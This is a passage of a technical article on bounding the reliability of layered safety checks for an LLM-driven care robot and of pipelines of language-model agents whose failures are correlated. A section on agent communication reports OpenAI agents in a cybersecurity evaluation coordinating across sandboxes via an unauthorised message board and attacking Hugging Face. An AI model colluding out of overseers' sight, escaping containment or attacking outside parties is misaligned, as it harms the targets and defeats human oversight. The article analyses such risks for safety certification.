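Even at 0.857, the robot would break at least one guarantee on one round in seven, or about three times a week if it made three rounds a day. Some of these breaches might be mild, such as entering a room during rest hours.

Two pairs of results are inconsistent. B2, supposedly a lower bound, is higher than the exact value that B3 gives for the same co-failure rates. B3 and B4 are supposedly both exact expressions for the same probability, but they differ by 3 percentage points.

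### Correcting B2

An extreme case shows the error in B2 most clearly. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 10% of rounds and work on all the others. The robot is then safe on 90% of rounds. B1 gives 0.7. Each pair fails together on 10% of rounds, so B2 adds 0.3 to that and gives 1.0, which would mean the robot is always safe.

B1 counts one failure for every layer that fails, so it overcounts rounds on which several layers fail. To correct this, B2 takes one off the count for every pair of failed layers. A round with one failed layer then counts once, and so does a round with two, since 2 − 1 = 1. But three failed layers form three pairs, so a round on which all three fail counts 3 − 3 = 0 times. B2 therefore exceeds the true probability of safety by exactly the probability that all three layers fail together. In the paper's illustration this is 0.004, the difference between 0.830 and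 0.826.

For three layers, B2 is an upper bound on safety, and it is exact only if all three never fail together. This agrees with the standard lower bound on the probability that at least one of several events occurs, given in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, 2017), because a lower bound on the probability of failure gives an upper bound on safety.

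Adding back two thirds of the pairwise sum gives a valid floor:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + (2/3) × S

The corrected formula counts a round once if one layer fails, 4/3 times if two fail, and once if all three fail. Every unsafe round counts at least once, so the result cannot be lower than the failure probability. The general version, for n events, replaces 2/3 with 2/n. Kwerel proved it in the 1970s, and Patil and Tanaka (2021) give it in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*. It is the best bound obtainable from the two sums alone. Bensalem and colleagues cite Kwerel in support of B2 but leave out the factor 2/n. In the extreme case above, the corrected formula gives 0.9, the true value. For the care robot, it gives 0.81.

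An analyst who knows each pair's co-failure probability separately can often do better with Hunter's bound. For three layers, it adds the two largest pairwise probabilities to B1 and ignores the third. This works because every unsafe round falls into at least one of three groups: the User Layer's failures, the Operational Layer's failures on rounds where the User Layer worked, and the Functional Layer's failures on rounds where the Operational Layer worked. The three groups' probabilities add up to the sum of the layers' failure probabilities minus two pairwise probabilities. The layers can be taken in any order, so the analyst can choose to subtract the two largest. If the pairs fail together on 4%, 1% and 1% of rounds, Hunter's bound adds 5 percentage points to B1, compared with 4 for the two-thirds rule.

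The difference can be much larger in systems with many events. Patil and Tanaka calculated the probability that a robot hits an obstacle at any step along a path, and compared the bounds with 100,000 simulated runs for each of 100 paths. The mean error was 41% for the plain sum, 38% for Kwerel's bound and 9% for Hunter's. Kwerel's correction hardly helps because 2/n is tiny when a path has many steps.

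### More co-failure does not make this robot less safe

If each layer's own failure rate stays the same, the true risk falls as the layers share more failures, as it does in any chain. When each pair of layers fails together with probability r, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77 + 2r. Bensalem and colleagues warn instead that the true risk rises along with B2 as the layers share more failures. A shared language model makes the robot less safe only if it also makes individual layers fail more often, and in that case the figures 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 no longer apply.

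The paper also treats B2 as valid for any r up to 0.077, where B2 would reach 1. With these layers, r cannot exceed 0.05, because two layers cannot fail together more often than the User Layer fails. At r = 0.05, B2 gives 0.92, which is higher than the 0.90 that the Operational Layer can achieve alone. The true value is 0.87, which the two-thirds formula also gives.

The paper also suggests raising B1 without measuring co-failures, by using facts about how the layers are built. For example, the Functional Layer can rely on a model of the robot's motion that has nothing in common with the language model. For this the paper cites Salako (2025). *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* derives the best possible bounds for events such as "at least two out of three", but when every layer has to work, its formula reduces to B1. Raising that floor requires evidence that failures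 coincide at least sometimes. An upper limit on how often they coincide doesn't help, because B1 already assumes the worst case, in which they never do. If the User and Functional Layers failed independently, they would fail together on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of rounds, and the floor would rise from 0.770 to 0.774.

### Where the factors in B4 come from

The assumptions behind B3 determine the factors in B4. If the User and Operational Layers fail together on 2% of rounds, both work on 87%, so P(O | U) is 0.87/0.95, or 0.916. The last factor is 0.826/0.87, or 0.949, and the product is again 0.826. The paper's 0.857 must therefore be for a robot with different failure probabilities.

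Over 1,000 rounds, that robot's User Layer would work on 950, and with P(O | U) at 0.94 the Operational Layer would fail on 57 of those. But the Operational Layer is supposed to fail on 100 rounds in all, so the other 43 failures must be among the 50 rounds on which the User Layer fails. When a bad plan gets past the User Layer, then, the Operational Layer would fail too in 86% of cases. In these figures, the gain over the simple product comes from this very high rate of co-failure, although Bensalem and colleagues attribute it to the User Layer filtering out plans that would cause trouble later.

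A more natural reading is that 0.90 is the Operational Layer's score on unfiltered plans and 0.94 is its score on the plans it receives in the assembled robot. Filtering could well explain the difference, but then 0.90 isn't the layer's reliability in this robot, and B1 should not use it. Filtering could also lower the score by leaving the layer with a larger share of difficult plans. The paper accepts that the direction of the effect has to be measured.

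The supplier of the Operational Layer cannot make that measurement alone, because someone has to run the layers together and record after each round whether each guarantee held. Without such records, B4 guarantees no more than B1's 0.770.

The paper calls the factors "independently estimable". An auditor can indeed examine them one at a time, but only in records of the assembled robot, and those records already contain the answer. If the guarantees hold through the first layer on 950 of 1,000 rounds, through the second on 893 and through the third on 857, the product is

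950/1,000 × 893/950 × 857/893 = 857/1,000

The intermediate counts cancel, so the auditor could have just counted the safe rounds. Splitting the figure still helps locate where safety is lost, and it can save work after a change. If the maker replaces the Functional Layer, the first two factors may still be valid, whereas a new User Layer could change all three. The feedback in the Room 18 example complicates this, because the Functional Layer's reports lead the other layers to make new decisions.

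### Can a strong layer make up for a weak one?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that strengthening one layer cannot compensate for a gap in another. This is true of the ceiling, because the robot can never be safer than its weakest layer. If the Operational Layer is at 0.90, perfect User and Functional Layers would still leave the robot at 0.90.

Under B1, gains in some layers can offset a loss in another, because the bound depends only on the sum of the three probabilities. In the paper's example, sensor trouble reduces the Operational Layer from 0.90 to 0.75, and B1 drops from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings B1 back only to 0.73. It can't recover fully because the Operational Layer lost 15 percentage points, and the other two could gain at most 13 combined. If the Operational Layer had fallen only to 0.85, raising the others to 0.99 would have lifted B1 to 0.83,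 above its original 0.77.

The paper makes the same claim for B4 because the loss enters by multiplication, but multiplication doesn't prevent compensation either. If P(O | U) falls in proportion, from 0.94 to 0.888, and the other two factors rise to 0.99, the product rises from 0.857 to 0.870.

The claim makes more sense as a statement about kinds of harm. A better Functional Layer prevents collisions, but it does not stop the robot from entering a bathroom with its cameras on. A maker could reduce collisions and allow more privacy breaches while keeping the overall probability constant, and that single figure would not show the change. A care home concerned about both harms has reason to set a minimum for each layer as well as for the whole robot.

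### The argument for three stages

The paper also argues that three is the smallest number of stages that can do the job. The argument starts from the time at which information becomes available. The plan and the caregiver's permissions exist before the robot moves. The state of the corridor is unknown until the sensors observe it, and the robot's path and the force of its arm don't exist until it is moving. Bensalem and colleagues derive three requirements from this:

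- The authorisation check must come before the robot acts, because it often cannot undo what it has done.
- The check on the surroundings must use observations of the actual surroundings.
- The check on motion must use the actual motion.

They then consider each way of merging two stages. If one check before the start covers both the plan and the surroundings, it must either rely on a guess about corridor conditions or assume the worst and block nearly everything. If that check waits for sensor data, the robot may already have begun an unauthorised plan. If one check covers the surroundings and the motion, its result for the surroundings keeps changing as the robot moves, so the motion controller has no fixed assumption to rely on. If one component handles both authorisation and motion, it must do them at different times, so they remain two stages, and the surroundings still have to be checked.

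A checker that sees only the robot's plan cannot certify that the robot will stay within its domain. The plan could be identical on a day when Room 15 is free and on a day when staff are treating the resident, and the checker could not tell the two rounds apart.

The individual cases are less convincing. A parked robot could read the home's door sensors and schedule, then check the plan and the surroundings together before setting off. That would catch a procedure already under way in Room 15, though not one that began later. The second case requires a verdict on the surroundings fixed before the robot moves, but the paper's Operational Layer keeps checking during the round. In the Room 18 example, it issues new constraints some time after the robot starts moving. Each new verdict could be treated as the start of a new segment with its own contracts, but a single component could do the same.

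A more basic objection concerns what counts as a layer. Suppose one program receives the plan, then the sensor data, then the motion data, and checks each as it arrives. It meets all three requirements. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program is a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. That definition makes a counterexample impossible, because any single checker that meets the requirements counts as three layers. They have shown that the checks need information from three different times, but not that a maker must build three components and certify each one.

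They rely on auditing for that further step. If the boundaries are hidden, nobody can inspect one part without the others or estimate the separate factors in B4. This is a good reason to make boundaries explicit, but the chain rule is also exact for a two-stage design, with two factors. If one component checked both the surroundings and the motion, the paper's figures would give the robot the same guarantee as before, 0.95 × 0.902 = 0.857, although an auditor could no longer see the separate factors 0.94 and 0.96.

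### What the paper leaves open

Bensalem and colleagues regard the four expressions as targets for certification and say that nobody can yet issue certificates based on them. One obstacle is that an agent's steps depend on what it has already done, while the usual formulas for test size assume independent trials. They also cite the fact that a language model may produce different plans from the same instruction, but trials can be random and still independent, as successive throws of dice are. Trials become dependent when something carries over between them, such as the earlier conversation or the robot's stored memory.

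Treating a whole round as one trial would avoid the dependence between steps within it, but testing would take much longer. At three rounds a day, one robot would need 2.7 years to complete the 3,000 failure-free rounds that support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Its rounds might still not be independent, because it visits the same residents every day. The paper lists statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, including some that remain valid however long the testers collect data. None of them yet handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and a shared language model all at once.

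The shared model matters because several or all of the layers may use it to interpret the plan. The paper suggests basing the Functional Layer on physics and using different language models in the other layers. Even then, it says, some correlation is likely to remain because leading models learn from much of the same data.

Conditions can also drift after certification. The home's layout may change, or the language model may start to produce plans of a kind that nobody tested. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. The paper proposes robust contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by a proportionally small amount. This is plausible for physical quantities, because a slightly more slippery floor makes the stopping distance slightly longer. For instructions, the approach requires a measure of how far apart two meanings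 are. A plan that sends the robot to Room 13 instead of Room 12 differs by one digit but may put it in the room of someone who has refused such visits. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable measure exists for the plans of language models.

When the language model is updated, the contracts stay the same, but every factor that depends on the model has to be estimated again. The checks also take time, so the proposal covers only agents that plan far enough ahead to wait for them.

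When several agents work together, another robot or a scheduling program might send the care robot a message that leads it to a harmful plan, even though nobody gave a malicious instruction. The User Layer checks the authority of one human user, and no layer checks messages from other agents. The paper therefore suggests adding a fourth layer, a provenance layer with its own source of information, which traces each instruction back to a verified person. So even by the paper's own account, three layers are not always enough.

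### What "safe" leaves out

In all four expressions, "safe" means only that the three guarantees in the table hold. The argument about stages gives a minimum number of checks but doesn't show that the list of properties is complete.

The robot's main task is to find out whether residents are drinking enough, but no contract covers whether it judges this correctly. It could report that a dehydrated resident is well while following an authorised plan, staying within its domain and touching nobody. It could also bring ordinary water to someone who can safely swallow only thickened drinks, if no policy mentions that restriction. If such harms occurred on 2% of rounds, the lower bound on the probability of a round without harm would fall from 0.77 to 0.75. The contracts also count inaction as safe. Bensalem and colleagues note that a layer could meet its contract by blocking everything. The resident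 in Room 15 may still need a visit after the procedure.

In another respect, the definition is stricter than one based on harm, because a broken guarantee doesn't always hurt anyone. If the Operational Layer wrongly lets the robot into a crowded corridor, the Functional Layer may still prevent a collision. The layers therefore partly back each other up against injury, which makes it dangerous for them to fail together. Suppose an injury requires at least two layers to fail. If the layers failed independently, fewer than two would fail on 98.4% of rounds. Salako's formula, using only the separate certificates, guarantees this on only 88.5% of rounds. When all three guarantees had to hold, the corresponding figures were 78.7% and 77.0%.

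## Language-model agents that fail on the same tasks

The co-failure rates in the care-robot example were illustrations, but Bhardwaj and colleagues measured such rates in simpler systems. In August 2026 they reported on 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent did part of a task and handed its work to a second. They varied how much the two agents had in common. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on nine out of ten missions where either failed.

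### Three pairings of agents

The missions were short retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. A fixed program, rather than a language model, decided whether each agent had broken a hard rule of its contract. The first agent always ran the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The second agent ran the same model in a third of the missions, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company in another third, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest. Before collecting these results, the researchers recorded their hypotheses, the findings that would count against them, and their sample sizes.

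| Missions out of 6,000 | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |
| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 590 to 1,100 | 104 to 173 | 90 to 129 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the first agent's result has no bearing on the second's. In the same-model pairing, the second agent failed on 92% of the missions that the first had failed, which is odds of about 11.5 to 1. It failed on only 1.4% of the missions that the first had completed, which is odds of about 1 to 69. The ratio of these odds is nearly 800. (The published 784 includes a standard correction that adds a half to each count.)

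### What this does to a chain and to a backup

The first agent in the same-model pairing failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. These two rates are enough to calculate the first two columns of figures below.

| Outcome | Bound from separate rates | Prediction under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | At least 23.4% | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both fail | At most 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |

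Both observed figures are 21.6 percentage points above the prediction. The gaps are equal because overlapping failures change the number of missions completed by a chain and by a redundant pair by the same amount, in opposite directions. Suppose only the first agent fails one mission and only the second fails another. Swapping the second agent's results on these missions leaves its failure rate unchanged, but now both agents fail one mission and both succeed on the other. A chain then completes one mission instead of none, while a redundant pair completes one instead of both.

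The chain therefore succeeded much more often than the product of the two agents' success rates would predict, and came close to its ceiling of 60.6%, the first agent's success rate. For a redundant pair, the same counts are close to the worst case. If one correct agent had been enough, the pair would have failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with 37.2% for the second agent alone, because the first agent succeeded on only 52 of the 2,229 missions that the second failed.

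The paper's proofs distinguish the two cases, but its wording sometimes confuses them. One registered hypothesis calls the independence product "anti-conservative" but predicts that the chain will do better than the product, which would make the product too cautious. Bhardwaj and colleagues later warn practitioners not to multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model, citing the high rate of joint failure in a two-agent chain. But joint failures made that chain do better than its product. The warning is right for an agent meant to catch another agent's mistakes. For the chain, 38.1% was a safe figure in this experiment, although only 23.4% would have been safe whatever the dependence.

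### Agents that never see each other's work

When one agent hands its work to another, both can fail without sharing a weakness, because the first agent's mistake may spoil the second's input. The researchers therefore also ran smaller experiments in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. In one arrangement at least one of two agents had to succeed, and in the other at least two of three.

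The agents still tended to fail together. Even the weakest association, between models from different vendors working in parallel, had an odds ratio of about 18. In the handoff and the two smaller arrangements, the odds ratio for two copies of one model was roughly three to eight times that for two different models. Using different models therefore reduced the dependence, but much of it remained.

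In the three-agent arrangement, only one agent changed between conditions. The other two always ran Mistral Small, which provided a check on the experiment. If a change in the online service or the mix of tasks had caused the differences, it should have affected this pair as well. The pair's odds ratio stayed between about 160 and 205, and none of 15 comparisons between conditions was statistically significant. These comparisons apply five statistics to the same three pairs of conditions, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 separate checks would be.

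The researchers had also predicted that dependence would fall further when the second model came from another vendor, but they report that this hypothesis failed. In the handoff, the odds ratios were 131 with the same vendor and 107 with different vendors, which are too close to distinguish. The three-agent arrangement showed no clear difference either. With two agents in parallel, the same-vendor pair's odds ratio was about 1.6 times as high, and the 95% interval only just excluded equality. The experiment doesn't show that vendors are irrelevant, because all three estimates point in the predicted direction and each condition used only one model.

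The answer also depends on the statistic. The registered measure was a correlation, which is sensitive to how often each agent fails, and in the handoff it was lower for the same-vendor pair than for the different-vendor pair. Ministral failed on 51% of missions, often alone, which pulled the correlation down. After seeing this, Bhardwaj and colleagues based their conclusion on the odds ratio, and they disclose the change. Someone choosing a backup would care more about the share of the better agent's failures that the other agent avoids. By the published counts, that share is 2% for the same model, 3% for the same vendor and 10% for the different vendor. Gemma may have done best here simply because it was much better than Ministral at these tasks.

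### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint, and its lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the contract software it evaluates. The code and the registered plan are public, but the full mission logs are available only on request. The registration is in the project's own repository instead of an outside registry.

The missions came from only six task generators. If a model cannot do one of the six kinds of task, two copies of it will fail together on every mission of that kind. The published tables do not separate results by kind of task, so they do not show how much of the dependence arises this way. The models in the main experiment were also small by 2026 standards, and their answers were limited to 160 tokens (roughly 120 words).

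The failure rates of nearly 40% are far above any safety target, and rates that high limit how much assuming independence can underestimate joint failures. Two agents cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so the true rate of joint failure could be at most 2.5 times the prediction, and it reached that limit. When failures are rarer, the prediction can be too low by a much larger factor. In a secondary run of 1,901 missions, the first agent, Grok 4.5, failed only 33 times, and the second, Mistral Small, failed 113 times. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about twice. They failed together 33 times, because Mistral Small failed every time Grok did. This is the most joint failures that their separate rates allow, although a handoff that passes on errors could explain the entire overlap.

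### Do better models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

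Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with 130 models. They measured agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement measure κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that κ was higher among the more capable models.

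Those models are now old, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models whose average accuracy was 66%. If two models each have an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, whereas independence predicts 0.64%. Using models from different companies did not help much. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies as among three models from Google.

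*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that having different vendors is weak evidence that models fail independently, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because forecasters who all give an event a 70% chance are all wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

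Some evidence goes against the general claim that more capable models share more errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best-performing models, Claude and Gemini. That result covers 62 tasks, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.35. The available measurements also use different tasks and definitions of error, so the claim is plausible but not settled. None of them supports assuming that two models fail independently just because they perform well or come from different companies.

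### What a vote gains

A vote among language models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Voting helped the three leading judges slightly in their 400 cases, where the vote was 93.3% accurate and their average was 92%. On 300 cases about harmful content, the vote scored 68%, below their average of 71%.

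Weak members can keep a majority vote from outperforming its best member, even when the members share few errors. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three models from different vendors extracted hazard codes from pages about chemicals. On pages with several codes, GPT-5-mini never failed in its runs, while the other two failed on 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. One failure doesn't show that the vote was less reliable than GPT-5-mini, but adding the other two models gave no benefit in this test.

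Software is a more favourable case. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's launch-interceptor experiment with programs written by five agent systems using 23 models, and found that combining three programs improved reliability on average. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of agent-written programs in which a three-way vote cut average failures by a factor of three, from about 387 to 131. The factor was about 19 for the human programmers of 1986. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a study in which combining models produced less than half the gain expected if they failed independently.

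Running several copies of one model is the cheapest form of redundancy and probably the weakest. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour in the card game Hanabi. Depending on the Claude model, all three copies were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.5 times as often. One cause was that most copies chose whichever answer came first in the list when the teammate had received no hint. When the teammate had received a hint, a group of four different Claude models misread the teammate 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the models in the mixed group were individually less accurate.

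### Difficult tasks or shared blind spots

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge the claim that models agree too much. They argue that models may be wrong together simply because some questions are hard. When they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers and accounted for it, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had considered the same explanation but judged it minor, because similarity rose only a little on harder questions.

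But the correction can also hide shared errors. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they appeared almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. Adding other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, revealed the shared errors. Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint failures can be explained as independent failures, given a suitable hidden property of each question. The data alone therefore cannot show whether the models share weaknesses or the questions are hard.

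One can calculate how often a redundant system fails without settling this, because differences in task difficulty also make components fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in models' rough numerical estimates. On a given question, errors in repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, the average errors of two different models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme questions. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces the random part of the error but not the shared part.

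The right remedy depends on why models fail together. If a task is hard for every model, adding another model will not help, and the maker needs a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule or a person. If only similar models share the error, a different model may catch it. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and small open ones. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged on their main test, but they measured difficulty with the small models' answers, which could miss questions that are hard only for strong models. Despite the low correlation between small and leading models, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three leading models from different companies.

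### When agents can communicate

Agents can also become dependent by exchanging information while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated over several days through an unauthorised shared message board, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain it.

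Isolation is a property of the whole system. It requires that no route connect any two agents, including a route through a service that each may legitimately use. Someone who inspects one sandbox at a time could approve all of them and overlook such a service. Separate certificates would also have to be extremely strong. If each of 1,200 sandboxes contained its agent with probability 99.9%, the sum bound on the probability that all of them held would be zero. Even if the sandboxes failed independently, that probability would be only about 30%.

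Communication between agents also affects what tests can establish. The usual calculations treat 1,200 runs as 1,200 independent trials, but if one agent finds a way around a safeguard and tells the others, that discovery can cause hundreds of failures. If agents can communicate in use but not during testing, their test results may greatly understate how often they fail together.

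## What joint tests add to separate certificates

The mission experiment measured how often two agents fail together, but a rate for pairs doesn't directly give the reliability of a system with three or four agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate a lower bound on that reliability from such measurements, without assuming anything about how the components depend on each other. Their method needs more evidence than separate certificates but less than tests of the whole system, and it works for any components run together on the same tasks.

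### From pairs to a system of three

Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of tasks, and the system works only if all three succeed. These figures alone give no positive lower bound on the system's success rate, because 3 × 0.6 − 2 is negative. Now suppose joint tests show that each pair succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks, compared with the 36% expected if the components were independent.

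On any task, three components can produce eight patterns of success and failure. A joint distribution gives each pattern a probability. It fits the measurements if no probability is negative, all eight add up to 1, and they match every measured success rate, individual or joint. For example, the four patterns in which the first component succeeds must total 0.6, and the two in which the first and second both succeed must total 0.465. These conditions are all linear, so an analyst can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest probability that all three components succeed in any distribution that fits.

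This example is simple enough to solve by hand. The measurements are the same for every component, so we can treat the components alike without changing the answer. Let p be the success rate of each component, q the rate at which a given pair succeeds together, and a the probability that all three succeed. Then:

P(a given pair succeeds and the third fails) = q − a

P(a given component succeeds alone) = p − a − 2(q − a) = p − 2q + a

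Neither probability can be negative, so a is at least 2q − p and at most q. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4652, the system works on between 33.0% and 46.5% of tasks. Both extremes are possible:

| Outcome, per 1,000 tasks | Lowest reliability | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 330 | 465 |
| Exactly two succeed | 404 | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 404 |
| None succeeds | 265 | 130 |

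In both columns, each component succeeds on 600 tasks and each pair on 465. Finding out which column is closer to the truth therefore requires testing all three components together rather than running more tests on pairs.

The range also depends on how many components must succeed. If two out of three are enough, the left column is the best case, with 735 of 1,000 tasks working, and the right column is the worst, with 465. If one is enough, the system fails on between 13% and 26.5% of tasks. Any given pair of components also fails together on 26.5% of tasks, so pair tests can certify the benefit of adding a second component as a backup, but they can't show that a third adds anything.

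### Bounds that need less computation

The number of patterns doubles with each extra component. Four components have 16 patterns, twenty have about a million, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that jointly testing a fifty-stage pipeline is infeasible. They suggest certifying groups of stages and combining the certificates, which would give a lower floor, but they haven't measured how much lower.

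Hunter's bound, which improved the floor for the care robot, remains practical for large systems. David Hunter published it in 1976, and Keith Worsley gave a version in 1982. The components are points in a tree, which connects them all without loops. The bound is the sum of the components' failure probabilities minus the co-failure probability of each linked pair. It is an upper bound on the system's failure probability because, when k components fail on a task, the tree links at most k − 1 pairs of them, so the task still counts at least once. The tree with the largest total co-failure probability gives the lowest bound, and a computer can find it quickly even for hundreds of components.

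For three components, Hunter's bound is already the best that pair data allow, and in the example it gives the same 33.0%. With four or more, linear programming can give a tighter bound. Suppose four components each fail on 10% of tasks. Components 1 and 2 fail together on 2%, as do 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, but the other two pairs never fail together. Hunter's bound can subtract only three of the four overlaps, because linking all four pairs would make a loop, so it puts system failure at no more than 40 − 6 = 34%. Any three of these components include a pair that never fails together, so no three can fail on the same task. The exact failure rate is therefore 40 − 8 = 32%, which is also the bound from linear programming.

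Salako's formulas use only the separate probabilities, and a computer can evaluate them almost instantly. They are most useful when a system needs some of its components but not all. Suppose three components vote by majority and fail on 20%, 2% and 1% of tasks. These rates add up to 23%, and a failed vote needs at least two component failures, so dividing by two gives an upper bound of 11.5% on failed votes. Every failed vote also includes a failure of at least one of the two better components, which lowers the bound to 2 + 1 = 3%. Salako's rule determines how many of the worst components to leave out of the sum. A follow-up by Salako and Muhammad, *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (2026), derives the same kind of bound from a more general theory and credits the original to earlier work by Hailperin and Rüger.

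Salako also shows that his framework can include any finite set of further measurements, whether exact figures or ranges, but in general the calculation must then cover every pattern of success and failure again.

### Adding sampling error

In practice, the 60% and 46.5% in the example would be estimates from a limited number of tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore replace each measured rate with a confidence interval, dividing the permitted 5% error among the intervals as before. They then use linear programming to find the lowest system reliability among all distributions whose rates lie within the intervals. If every interval contains its true rate, the true distribution is among those considered, so this minimum is a valid lower bound on system reliability at 95% confidence.

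Small errors in several rates can lower the floor considerably. If each of the six rates in the example could be wrong by 5 percentage points, the worst case would be a single-component success rate of 65% and a pair rate of 41.5%, which would lower the floor from 33% to 2 × 41.5 − 65 = 18%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the method on four agents that ran the same model and worked on the same 717 missions. The system needed only three of the four agents to pass, but the researchers calculated a lower bound on the probability that all four would pass, which is a stricter requirement.

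| Measurements used | Range if the rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single rates and 6 pair rates | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.2455 |
| The same, plus 4 rates for groups of three | 0.5272 to 0.5342 | 0.4116 |

All four agents passed on 0.5328 of the missions, well above even the better floor. Most of the gap comes from sampling error. With exact rates, the pair data alone would guarantee 0.5077, and the rates for groups of three would add only 2 percentage points. These rates add nearly 17 points to the certified floor because they also make the calculation less sensitive to errors in the other rates. Four times as many missions would roughly halve the loss from sampling error and raise the two floors to about 0.38 and 0.47.

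Measuring more rates can lower the floor, because each new rate takes a share of the permitted error and so widens all the other intervals. An analyst can prevent this by choosing the longest list of rates in advance and always dividing the permitted error by the number of rates on that list. In the four-agent example, this fixed division reduces the pair-data floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

### When to test the whole pipeline instead

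All four agents passed on 382 of the 717 missions. A standard calculation from that count alone gives a lower bound of about 0.50 at 95% confidence, which is well above 0.4116 and requires no linear programming. By a rough calculation, the indirect method would need about twenty times as many missions to reach the same bound, even using the rates for groups of three.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore distinguish three tiers of evidence:

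- Tier 0: someone has run the complete system, and its success rate gives the bound directly.
- Tier 1: someone has run components together in smaller groups, and linear programming gives the bound.
- Tier 2: an analyst has fitted a statistical model of the dependence between components. The researchers use its result for diagnosis and never as a guarantee.

The indirect method is still needed when nobody has run the complete system. For example, one laboratory may have tested the first three agents together and another the last three, or the owners of the test records may release only counts for pairs. The groups can have different numbers of tests, because dividing the permitted error works whether or not the tests are independent. But all the tests must draw on the same mix of tasks.

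The components must also behave in the tests as they would in the pipeline. This is easiest to arrange when each agent receives the original task. If each agent instead hands its work to the next, the third agent's input depends on the second's output, so a test of the first and third without the second would measure a different system.

The researchers' software uses the Tier 1 calculation unless the user states that the complete system was run. If the user forgets to state this, the floor is weaker but still valid. Stating it when the complete system wasn't run makes the floor invalid, and the software can't detect the mistake because a table of passes and failures looks the same whether the results come from one run of the whole system or from several partial runs. The default doesn't protect a user who tests each agent alone on clean inputs and then lines up the results, because even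 the pair rates would be wrong for a pipeline in which agents pass on their errors.

### Why a fitted model can mislead

Engineers often use a model to extrapolate from pair data to the whole system. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives each component a hidden score that combines a factor shared by all components with the component's own noise. The component succeeds if its score is on the right side of a threshold. The analyst adjusts the thresholds and the weight of the shared factor until the model matches the measured rates.

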